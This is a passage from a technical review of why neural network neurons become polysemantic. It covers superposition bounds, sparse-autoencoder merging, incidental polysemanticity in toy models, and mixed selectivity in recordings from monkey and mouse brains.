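This equals 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has a single meaning, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs.

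Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so it fires when at least two of them are present. A neuron connected to a, b, c and d computes ReLU(a + b + c + d − 1) and responds to six pairs. To find out whether a and b are both present, a later step averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If a and b are present, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If a and c are present instead, only the neurons in this group that are also connected to c respond. If these make up a tenth of the group, the average is 0.1, which is small enough to ignore. Each neuron resembles the alarm that sounded when two of its three sensors were on, but its set of inputs is arbitrary and has no short description.

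If features are sparse and the error tolerance is fixed, the number of neurons this method needs grows only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. If the incoming features are in superposition, that number grows roughly as the square root of m. For a long chain of such logical steps, Hänni and colleagues' construction needs a width of roughly m^(2/3). It also needs a clean-up layer after each step to stop errors from accumulating, which doubles the depth.

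These results concern very large values of m, the number of features. In the simplest case, the proof requires a number of neurons proportional to log⁸ m. For 1,000 features, log⁸ m is about five million, ten times the number of pairs, so unless the unstated constant is small, the proof guarantees fewer neurons than pairs only for much larger sets of features. The proofs also assume that each feature is either on or off, and that features are sparse, meaning mostly off. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse.

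They also proved that a researcher can read all these pairs from a wide enough layer with random weights, even though the layer is untrained and nothing in the network uses the pairs. Being able to read a combination of features from a layer therefore does not show that the network computes with it.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a lower limit on network size by counting the different jobs that one network design must be able to do. One such job is to output m on/off features in a specified new order. There are m! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits of information. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that requires at least 2.3 million weights, and a square matrix of that many weights connects about 1,520 neurons. The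 job cannot be done with fewer neurons than this, while a layer with one neuron per feature would need a million.

Adler and Shavit showed that computing m features, whether for this job or for detecting m chosen pairs, takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit without making errors, as long as only a few features are present at once. Merely storing m features can take as few as log m neurons. The lower limit on computing features also limits how small a layer engineers can distil a model into.

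The method of Hänni and colleagues uses fewer neurons than this limit, but the two results don't conflict. Their method detects all the pairs, which is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which pairs matter. They also don't count the machinery that reads each pair from the layer.

For jobs of this kind, the same-size claim is provably true. If a layer computes a million separate features with fewer than a million neurons, some neurons must serve several features. But sharing neurons hardly reduces the information needed to describe the network. In the single-meaning version of the reordering job, each neuron has one connection, and naming one input out of a million takes 20 bits. The whole network could therefore be described in 20 million bits, against a minimum of 18.5 million for any design. Sharing is useful mainly because ordinary layers store and multiply full tables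 of weights, so empty connections take as much memory and computation as useful ones.

Elhage and colleagues similarly concluded that if a computer did arithmetic only for active neurons, splitting a polysemantic neuron into one neuron per feature would usually require no extra arithmetic. They therefore expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their blocks of neurons on each input.

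It is less certain that ordinary training finds such solutions. One toy model with 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 separate ReLU functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in its training targets, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the usual way, and the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues also learned to share neurons.

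### Noise in the stream and in the neurons

A transformer has much less room in its residual stream than in its MLP layers, because every layer writes to the same stream. With 30 layers of 4,000 neurons, a stream of 1,000 dimensions would have to carry the outputs of 120,000 neurons, and those outputs would interfere with one another. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue more generally that a perfect list of features would not remove this interference, because features in different parts of the model still influence one another through the narrow stream.

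*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons: superposition in both places would cause too much noise, the residual stream needs compression much more, correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile, and VPD, which breaks MLP layers into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents than there are neurons.

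To estimate the noise with invented numbers, suppose 50 features are present in a stream of 1,000 dimensions, each with a random direction. A neuron that reads one further feature receives a signal of 1 when that feature is present, plus interference from the other 50 that is typically about √(50/1,000) = 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 would usually separate the signal from the interference. If the neuron reads ten features, the signal from any one of them is still 1, but the interference rises to √(10 × 50/1,000) = 0.71, and the neuron would often fire when none of its features is present. The clean-up layers of Hänni and colleagues could reduce this noise, but they take up half the depth of the network.

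This means heavy sharing in the MLP layers would cause a lot of interference, but it doesn't rule out sharing between two or three features, where the interference would be 0.32 or 0.39. Real features also don't have random directions, and training can put features that often occur together at right angles. The count from VPD is weaker evidence than the noise argument, because a method can count only the subcomponents it finds. Turner and colleagues describe MLP neurons as polysemantic.

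Linsefors also addresses the objection that language models store more facts than they have neurons. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed how to build an MLP layer that stores F facts at the best possible rate, with a number of parameters proportional to F log F. They set the weights by formula, without training. The number of facts a layer can store therefore depends on its number of parameters, and a layer of 4,000 neurons that reads from and writes to a 1,000-dimensional stream has eight million weights. A neuron in such a layer must help to recall many facts, but that alone doesn't make it polysemantic. For example, a neuron for "capital cities" could help to recall nearly 200 of them. A neuron that helped to recall an arbitrary selection of facts would be a better candidate for polysemanticity.

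### When features that occur together end up merged

In the toy models, features that rarely occur together share neurons most easily, because interference does harm only when both are present. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) analysed the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders learn and found the opposite, that concepts which often occur together end up in a single dictionary feature.

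The difference comes from what each network is penalised for. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep its reconstruction error, or distortion, low under a limit on how many dictionary features it may use at once, which Mencattini and colleagues call the rate. Suppose it has two dictionary features and may use only one per input, and each input contains concept A alone, concept B alone, or both. With one feature for A and one for B, the error is 1 whenever both are present. Replacing the feature for B with a merged feature for "A and B" removes that error but creates an error of 1 whenever B appears alone. If A alone and B alone are equally common, merging gives the lower average error once more than a third of the inputs contain both.

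Mencattini and colleagues proved that requiring every dictionary feature to have one meaning can never improve the best achievable combination of rate and distortion, and makes it strictly worse when the best dictionary is polysemantic. The size of this penalty depends on how often concepts occur together, and for some data it is zero. They score polysemanticity by comparing each dictionary feature with the true concept closest to it in direction. A feature that matches one concept exactly scores 0, and an equal mixture of two concepts at right angles scores 0.5. In one experiment with four concepts and three dictionary features, training began with a nearly single-meaning dictionary and moved to a mixed one as the error fell.

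This result concerns the sparse autoencoder, which is the researchers' tool, and not the model under study. The analysis assumes that the model's concepts lie at right angles, with no superposition, and the autoencoder still merges them. A dictionary feature that mixes two concepts is therefore no evidence that the model's neurons mix them or that the model lacks capacity. The result also does not contradict the toy models, because the network of Elhage and colleagues also merged features that occurred together when it lacked the capacity to keep them apart.

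Every calculation in favour of sharing assumes a shortage of neurons, dimensions or active dictionary features. These calculations don't rule out sharing when there is no shortage, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work arguing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

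## Toy networks in which neurons are shared despite spare room

Lecomte and colleagues trained a toy network with at least one neuron for every feature, and some neurons still came to represent two. They described the effect in a November 2023 forum post, *Incidental Polysemanticity*, and a 2024 workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* They call it incidental because it depends on the random starting weights and the course of training, and the network doesn't need it to perform well.

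### The network and its data

The network is close to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. It turns n feature values into m activations and then tries to reproduce the original values:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh)

There are no biases, and m is at least as large as n. Each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training also adds a penalty, called L1 regularisation, to the squared error:

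penalty = λ × (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|)

Without the penalty, the feature directions could rotate freely, as in Elhage and colleagues' model, so individual neurons matter only because of the penalty. A feature that produces an activation of 1 on one neuron incurs a penalty of λ, while the same feature spread evenly over four neurons produces four activations of 0.5 and incurs a penalty of 2λ. The penalty is therefore lowest when each feature is on a single neuron.

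A single neuron can represent two features. For example, "dog" might connect to a neuron with weight 1 and "aeroplane" with weight −1. The sign of the activation shows which feature is present, and the ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero. The two never cancel because no input contains both. The network therefore reproduces each feature exactly, with the same penalty as if each had its own neuron.

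Elhage and colleagues' smallest model used the same arrangement to fit two features into one dimension. This network may have thousands of empty neurons next to the shared one.

### How two features end up on one neuron

At the start of training, every feature has a small random weight to every neuron, and one of these weights happens to be the largest. Leaving out constant factors, a positive weight w then changes at the rate

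(1 − L²) × w − λ − interference

where L is the length of the feature's direction. The first term lengthens the direction towards 1 and is proportional to the weight, so large weights gain more. The penalty takes the same amount from every weight. Apart from interference, weights above λ/(1 − L²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink to zero.

With λ = 0.01 and L² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the feature concentrates on fewer neurons, L² approaches 1 and the threshold rises. At L² = 0.98, the threshold is 0.5, so the weight of 0.2 would shrink too. This continues until one weight is left, usually the one that started largest. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that this process takes training time proportional to 1/λ.

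Interference hardly affects this contest at first, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. It matters once two features have concentrated on the same neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading on the other, and training shrinks both weights until at least one of the features no longer uses the neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU removes the false readings, so training has no error to correct and does not separate the features.

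The workshop paper names neural noise (random disturbances in the neurons' activity) as another possible cause. Earlier work suggests how noise could replace the penalty. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on noisy data adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire rarely and specialise in the features that vary most. However, they added noise to the data, not to the hidden layer. In a hidden layer like this one, bell-curve noise of equal strength in every neuron can't favour placing features on single neurons, because it has the same distribution after any rotation, but noise that independently adds or subtracts a fixed amount at each neuron does distinguish the neuron axes.

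### How many shared neurons to expect

With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each feature is equally likely to start with its largest weight on any of the m neurons, so the two features of a pair start on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

n(n − 1) / 2m

The same calculation explains why people in a small group often share a birthday. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so on average 253/365 ≈ 0.69 pairs share a birthday, even though there are almost 16 days for each person.

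The two weights have opposite signs in half of the collisions, and only these collisions survive, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n(n − 1)/4m.

| Features | Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 256 | 4,096 | 8 | 4 |

With 100 features and 10,000 neurons, nearly four in five trained networks should have no shared neurons. With 1,000 features, the same network should have a hundred times as many collisions, which gives an expected 25 shared neurons. Bringing that number below one would take about 250,000 neurons, but sharing is already uncommon with 10,000, since the 25 shared neurons hold only 50 of the 1,000 features.

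Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As predicted, the number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the total number of neurons, and they call the predicted factor of 1/4 "fairly accurate". By the end of training, all the weights were either zero or close to 1 or −1. In the narrowest network, the formula implies that about as many neurons stay empty as hold two features. The experiments matter because Lecomte and colleagues analysed how each feature becomes concentrated without interference but could not prove how all three forces behave together.

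This result shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has spare room. The same-size claim is false for this network, because giving each feature its own neuron produces exactly the same loss.

### Does the result depend on the training data?

A commenter on *Incidental Polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends heavily on the rule that no input contains two features. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared together, their contributions to the shared neuron, 1 and −1, would cancel to an activation of 0, and the network would output neither. The commenter expected polysemanticity to fall sharply if features occurred independently, and probably to disappear if features were common enough and training lasted long enough.

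The researchers agreed that the result depends on this rule but replied that the rule is fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. They also agreed that someone should vary how often features occur together and measure the effect, which the post's experiments did not do.

If two features already share a neuron, training might not separate them when they only occasionally appear in the same input. Separating them requires raising one feature's weight on another neuron from zero. Raising that weight by a small amount ε increases the penalty in proportion to ε, but reduces the error on inputs with both features only in proportion to ε². The first small steps therefore make the loss worse, and the network can remain stuck with a shared neuron even though a better solution exists. If the features often appear together, training could still prevent the overlap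 earlier, while each feature is spread over many neurons.

The effect of co-occurrence also depends on the training objective. In the sparse autoencoders that Mencattini and colleagues analysed, frequent co-occurrence merged concepts instead of separating them, whether or not the concepts were positively correlated.

Lecomte and colleagues point out that L1 regularisation is not very common and is not the main reason features line up with neurons in modern networks. Another limitation is that their hidden neurons can take negative values, which ordinary ReLU neurons can't, so two features in a ReLU layer could not share a neuron by using opposite signs. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing could be harmless in other ways. For example, if two features never occur in the same context, later layers could use the context to tell them apart.

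### Spare neurons in networks with nonlinear hidden layers

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons and ordinary activation functions on a task that needs far fewer. Each input is a list of 60 numbers from one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers indicate the cluster. Each cluster uses a different one of the next 25 numbers to determine the correct answer, and the last ten are irrelevant. The network isn't given the cluster label, so it has to infer the cluster and then apply that cluster's rule.

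Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its input weights pointed almost entirely towards the two numbers that matter for one cluster. They called a specialised neuron monosemantic if more than half of its activation energy (its average squared activation) came from that cluster. A neuron that fired equally on all clusters would get 4% of its energy from each. The last column below is the product of the two percentages before it.

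| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised | Monosemantic, among specialised neurons | Both, among active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU, a gated ReLU | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU, a smooth gated function | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Even with about 160 neurons available for each cluster, most active neurons did not meet both conditions. The share of specialised neurons differed by 62 percentage points between ReLU and GELU, while the standard deviation across three ReLU runs with different starting weights was less than one point. The starting weights may still determine which neuron serves which cluster, but they had little effect on how many neurons specialised.

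These networks are weaker evidence for accidental sharing than those of Lecomte and colleagues. A neuron that failed the test might respond to several unrelated things, or it might compute something useful for many clusters. The measurements also don't show whether the network would perform worse if the mixed neurons were specialised. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that as the number of clusters grows, a network that can specialise needs far fewer training examples than methods that use one small set of directions for all clusters. This counts against the idea that mixing is generally better for learning.

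The starting point had more influence in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), where toy models became more monosemantic when their biases started out negative on average. This did not increase the loss, because it steered training towards a different solution that was just as good. Compared with the best L1-regularised model, a model with negative starting biases and no penalty had a lower loss and was about as monosemantic. A strong L1 penalty hurt performance, while a weak one left more polysemantic neurons.

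The penalty reduced polysemanticity in those experiments but helps to produce it in Lecomte and colleagues' network. The results are compatible because a penalty on activity favors representing each feature with few neurons but doesn't prevent two features from sharing a neuron.

### How much sharing in large models is accidental

None of these experiments measures how much of the sharing in large models is accidental. Lecomte and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether anyone could tell accidental from necessary sharing by looking only at the finished network. In their toy network, the empty neurons show that the sharing is accidental, but the number of features in a large model is unknown. Shi and colleagues note that labeling what neurons respond to does not establish how many features a layer holds or how their directions are arranged.

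Lecomte and colleagues propose a way to separate two features that share a neuron by accident. Their method copies the neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adds a little noise to their incoming weights, and continues training. Each copy might then take over one feature. They do not report testing this. Success in a large model would still not show why the features had shared a neuron, because copying also gives the network an extra neuron.

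## Brains and networks that combine several signals into one decision

If the required-mixing explanation is right, even a network with spare neurons would need some neurons that respond to combinations of signals. Neuroscientists developed the argument to explain recordings from brain areas that guide choices.

### A decision that no weighted sum can make

Suppose a system should act if exactly one of two signals, a and b, is on, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). One neuron encodes a, another encodes b, and a later neuron acts when the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold t. It must not act when both signals are off, so t can't be negative. It must act when either signal is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the neuron also acts when both signals are on, and no choice of weights and threshold implements XOR.

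A third neuron that responds to the product ab solves the problem:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For on/off signals, a ReLU neuron can compute the product as ReLU(a + b − 1).

A neuron has pure selectivity if it responds to one variable. It has linear mixed selectivity if its response is a weighted sum of several variables, such as a + b, so switching a on adds the same amount whatever b is. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the effect of one variable depends on another, as in the product ab. Linear mixing doesn't help with XOR, because the later neuron could add a and b itself.

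The neuron for ab combines signals but has a single meaning, like the alarm neuron for "at least two sensors are on". XOR therefore proves that some decisions need neurons that respond to combinations of signals, but it doesn't prove that any decision needs a neuron with several unrelated meanings.

### More dimensions instead of fewer

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, make the argument geometrically. Suppose a sound is loud or quiet and a picture has high or low contrast. The neurons' responses to the four combinations are four points in a space with one axis per neuron. If every neuron's response is a weighted sum of loudness and contrast, the points lie on a plane, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. One neuron with a nonlinear response can move a corner off the plane. The points then form a tetrahedron, and a later neuron can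 divide them into any two groups.

The advantage of nonlinear mixing grows with the number of values each variable can take. Two variables with ten values each have 100 combinations. Purely selective neurons can spread these over at most 19 dimensions, however many neurons there are, while neurons that mix the variables nonlinearly can spread them over 100 dimensions. The number of yes/no rules that a simple later neuron can apply grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

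Mixed selectivity expands a representation, as when the XOR network turned two signals into the activity of three neurons. Recordings of mixed selectivity therefore don't support the argument that neurons become polysemantic because a network has to compress its inputs, as it does in superposition.

Fusi and colleagues point out that brains also need to reduce dimensions. In their example, each of two neurons responds to the sound at one ear, and the task is to tell which sound is louder. Only the difference in loudness matters, and keeping only that makes it easier to learn the right boundary from a few examples. They say that if a task depends on a single variable, the best representation encodes only that variable.

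### Monkeys that had to remember two objects

Fusi and colleagues rely mainly on an experiment they published with others in 2013. Two monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, they then saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched. In others, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two remembered ones in their original order. With four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions.

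The researchers analysed 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead important for planning and short-term memory. One neuron responded mostly to either of two objects, but only when they came second, after one particular first object, and before the looking test. Information was also spread across neurons. Even after the researchers added noise to make each neuron's average response the same for both kinds of test, a classifier could still identify the upcoming test from all the neurons together.

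The 24 conditions can be divided into two groups in 2²⁴ ways, or about 17 million. To measure dimensionality, the researchers estimated how many of these divisions a linear classifier could reproduce on new trials. If it can reproduce all of them, the dimensionality is 24. The estimated dimensionality approached 24 as the researchers added neurons, including artificial ones they made by swapping the object labels in real recordings. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity stayed below eight dimensions.

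The dimensionality of the neural responses dropped when the monkeys made mistakes in the looking test. The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the objects, since a classifier could still identify both from the neurons' responses. This drop remained when the researchers removed the linear part of the responses, but became negligible when they removed the nonlinear part. So nonlinear mixing was weaker before wrong choices, although something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the weaker mixing and the mistakes.

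A brain could also reach 24 dimensions with a separate neuron for each condition, giving every neuron one meaning. The researchers ruled this out for their recordings because the neurons responded too broadly. Miller and Fusi (2013) describe the higher levels of the cortex as containing "a mix of disparate, seemingly unrelated, information", which is close to the definition of polysemanticity.

But the advantage of such broad mixing over one neuron per combination is that it takes fewer neurons. Ten variables with four values each have over a million combinations, and no brain area has enough neurons to dedicate some to each combination for every set of ten variables it might need. The required-mixing explanation therefore depends on the main premise of the capacity explanation, that neurons are scarce. Fusi and colleagues also argue directly from scarcity. Training a monkey on a demanding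 task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons, so if each neuron served one task, a monkey could learn only two or three such tasks. That argument shows that tasks share neurons, but not that those neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron with a single meaning can serve many tasks.

High dimensionality is also most useful to a system that has to learn new rules quickly, because a simple readout can then implement almost any rule. The 2013 paper itself states that high dimensionality isn't strictly necessary for complex tasks, though it makes the circuits much simpler.

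### Protection against noise

Nonlinear mixing can help even when no later neuron needs the combination. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares how well different codes withstand noise when they use the same energy, measured as the sum of the neurons' squared firing rates.

If objects come in two colours and two shapes, a pure code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates two neurons at strength 1. A mixed code has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, and for the same energy a red square can activate its neuron at strength √2, or about 1.41. The activity patterns for a red square and a red triangle are 2 apart in the mixed code, compared with 1.41 in the pure code. If every neuron has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, an ideal decoder mistakes the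 object about 1.8% of the time with the pure code and 0.13% with the mixed code. Johnston and colleagues found that with more features and values, pure codes could produce several orders of magnitude more errors than mixed codes.

Both codes in this small example use four neurons, but mixed codes usually need many more. For objects with six features that each take ten values, their formulas give:

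| Features combined by each neuron | Neurons needed | Squared separation per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2 |

When Johnston and colleagues also counted the energy needed to keep neurons alive, the best code often combined some features but not all. This kind of mixing becomes more useful as the number of neurons grows, while the sharing described in the capacity explanation becomes less useful.

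Each neuron in these codes has one meaning, such as "red square". Johnston and colleagues note that rotating the whole code can make almost every neuron take part in representing every object. The rotation doesn't change the distances between the objects, so the error rate also stays the same if the noise is equally strong in every neuron. Noise is therefore a reason to represent combinations, but not to prefer polysemantic neurons to single-meaning ones.

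Johnston and colleagues also analysed 61 neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that sorted moving dots into two categories and, on some trials, made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Forty neurons responded to a category or an eye movement alone, and 31 responded to a particular combination, with some neurons in both groups. The monkeys had no reason to combine the two in this task. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the brain mixes them for reliability. The mixing could also arise by chance, since Fusi and colleagues point out that a layer of nonlinear neurons with random weights produces nonlinear mixed selectivity without any training.

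Bats switch between the two codes, according to research that Johnston and colleagues describe. When a bat turns quickly, more of its head-direction neurons combine horizontal and vertical angle, and when it travels far with little turning, more of them encode one angle. The mixed code is more useful during fast turns because it makes fewer errors when there is little time to average out noise, while the pure code gives finer detail over longer periods.

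### Mice that combined memory with vision

Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice on a decision that is an XOR. A mouse ran along a virtual corridor, first past black or white walls and then through a stretch without them. At the end it saw black on one side and white on the other, and was rewarded for turning towards the colour it had seen earlier. The mouse needed both the remembered colour and the current layout to determine the correct turn. After two to four months of training, the mice chose correctly about 90% of the time.

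In several areas at the back of the cortex, Kira and colleagues found neurons that mixed the remembered colour with the current view. These neurons were mostly active for one of the four combinations, such as "black earlier, white on the left now", and were about six times as active for it as for the others. Very few neurons encoded only the correct direction.

Other mice ran through the same maze without having to choose a turn. They had far fewer mixed neurons, and the mixing was closer to linear. Random wiring or a simple response to the walls would have produced similar neurons in both groups, so this is good evidence that learning to make the decision created the mixing. The mixing also weakened before the trained mice made mistakes. In the retrosplenial cortex, an area important for navigation, neurons carried 86% less information about the correct direction on error trials.

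Kira and colleagues argue that mixed neurons would be useful even if later neurons could compute XOR from pure ones. A decoder that uses pure neurons has to identify both cues. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, its answer is right only 82% of the time, including the cases in which two errors cancel. A decoder that uses mixed neurons has to identify only the XOR, and it was more accurate in simulations with equal numbers of neurons.

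None of this proves that the mice needed the mixed neurons. When the researchers suppressed a large part of the retrosplenial cortex, the mice got only 56% of turns right, close to chance, but the suppression affected the other neurons there as well as the mixed ones. Kira and colleagues say that a test would have to manipulate the mixed neurons specifically. Even if that test showed that the mice needed them, it would be evidence that they need combination neurons, not polysemantic ones, because "black earlier, white on the left now" is a single condition.

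### How common is arbitrary mixing?

Neuroscientists have other explanations for neurons that seem to respond to many things. In *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*, Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024) compared four accounts using recordings from 113 neurons in the superior colliculus of monkeys, a brain area that helps to control eye movements. The monkeys searched a grid of coloured discs for the one with a reward. For each neuron, the researchers measured how much information it carried about whether a disc had the target colour, whether it stood out from its neighbours, and whether the monkey had already looked at it.

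| Account | What a neuron encodes | Neurons that fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Category-free mixed selectivity | Arbitrary combinations of variables | 4 |
| Decision-variable selectivity | A quantity the task needs, such as the expected value of looking at a disc | 13 |
| Code switching | Different variables at different moments | 13 |
| Functional specialisation | One variable | 25 |
| No account | | 58 |

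Only four neurons fitted the code-switching account, which most resembles polysemanticity. A code-switching neuron might look polysemantic to someone who pooled its responses over time, whereas a decision-variable neuron combines several signals but has one meaning. The counts are rough because Leite and colleagues tuned the classification rules by hand and could not classify half the neurons. They consider coding more flexible in the prefrontal cortex than in this area.

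*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* compares many regions of the cortex and reports that neurons fall into distinct categories in only a few, all in primary sensory areas. This fits the view that mixing is widespread. But a linear readout could separate the activity patterns almost as well as possible in every region, including those with categories, so a region can apparently support flexible readouts even when its neurons fall into distinct categories.

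All these counts of mixed neurons depend on which variables researchers choose. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron that responds to both horizontal and vertical position. Researchers tend to call it selective for one variable because the two coordinates have similar meanings, but they tend to call a neuron mixed if it encodes position and context. A neuron that seems selective for one variable may also turn out to be mixed in a more demanding experiment.

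Neurons within one brain area can also mix some signals while keeping others separate. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the hand or shoulder on either side of the body. Separate groups of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder, but neurons within each group mixed information about the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted.

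### From a detailed mixture to an abstract decision

The mouse neurons encoded particular combinations of cues, like entries in a look-up table. Kira and colleagues say it is unclear whether such a code could handle new cues. A neuron that encoded the abstract fact that two colours match could handle them, because its response would not depend on which colours they were.

In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) found neurons of this abstract kind in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two displays of one, three or nine dots and judged whether both had the same number. A coloured square shown afterwards indicated which answer meant releasing a bar and which meant holding it, so the monkeys couldn't plan the movement while they decided.

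While the displays were visible, the neurons carried detailed information about number and order. A classifier trained to decode the first number could not decode the second, because the same number produced different activity in each position. After the second display disappeared, this detail faded and the activity mainly reflected the judgement "same" or "different", which took up only a few dimensions. A classifier trained on this judgement with two of the numbers also worked on trials with the third. This shows that the code was general, but it doesn't show that the monkeys could judge unfamiliar numbers, because they had practised with all three.

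Of the 117 neurons that encoded the decision, 68 (58%) responded to none of the other factors tested. The rest also carried information about the numbers. In this task, a detailed mixture of information became an abstract decision, and many of the neurons that represented the decision appeared to have only one meaning. This is evidence against the idea that abstraction itself requires polysemantic neurons, although some of the 68 might respond to something the experiment didn't vary.

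### Networks that learn several tasks

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the task and train again. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured synergy, which is information that several neurons carry together but that no smaller group of them carries. For two sources, the information about an outcome splits into four parts:

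total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

If each XOR input is on half the time, independently of the other, one input alone gives no information about the output, but both together give one bit, which is entirely synergistic. If the task is only to copy the first input, the bit is unique to that input.

Proca and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, on either XOR or copying, then removed neurons one by one. Removing the most synergistic neurons first hurt performance more than removing the least synergistic first, especially for XOR. After training with strong dropout, the copying networks tolerated the loss of more than half their neurons, but the XOR networks still depended on the synergistic ones.

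Agents in a simulated three-dimensional world had to use the types of barrier around them to decide whether to move forwards or backwards. Synergy rose when the rule changed from an XOR of two barriers to an XOR of three, even though the agents never fully mastered the harder task. It did not rise when the agents had to walk further under the same rule.

The last experiment trained recurrent networks to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through one of two sets of inputs, which represented different senses. Some networks learned two tasks that used the same set, and others learned two tasks that used different sets. When training alternated between the tasks, the networks that used both sets developed more synergy. When these networks learned one task after the other, they partly forgot the first and had less synergy.

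These results support the view that joining sources requires neurons to work together, but they don't show that the neurons had several meanings. In the XOR example, one neuron represents input a and another represents input b. Each has one meaning, yet their information about the answer is entirely synergistic. Learning several tasks also doesn't always lead to shared neurons. In the softplus networks of Saha and colleagues, most neurons specialised in one of two tasks.

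### Artificial systems that fuse real signals

The claim that polysemantic neurons are essential for turning varied signals into decisions is most specific about systems such as robots, driving software and clinical models, but it has been tested least in those systems. Few studies examine their individual neurons, and recent work on robots mostly uses sparse autoencoders or other methods for finding directions in activation space.

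For clinical data, the most relevant evidence points against the claim. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines why models trained on several kinds of data, or modalities, often rely on only some of them. In these models, a separate encoder processes each modality, and a fusion network combines the results. The paper's main experiments used MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records.

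Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that the fusion network puts useful features of one modality on the same neurons as noise from another. Training can't remove the noise without also weakening those features, so the noise stays and hides anything useful in the modality it came from, which the model then ignores. They attribute the sharing to the way training tends to change the weights along only a few directions, and call the result a faulty allocation of capacity. This is a version of the training-accident explanation, in which shared neurons make the model worse.

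Their theory gives a minimum for the probability that a neuron mixes features from different modalities:

m(m − 1) × (size of the smallest encoder's output)² / (total size of all encoders' outputs)²

Here m is the number of modalities. The paper describes this as quadratic growth, but if all encoder outputs are the same size, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/m, which rises from 50% for two modalities to 80% for five and then levels off. The formula also omits the number of neurons in the fusion network, so it can't show how sharing would change in a wider network.

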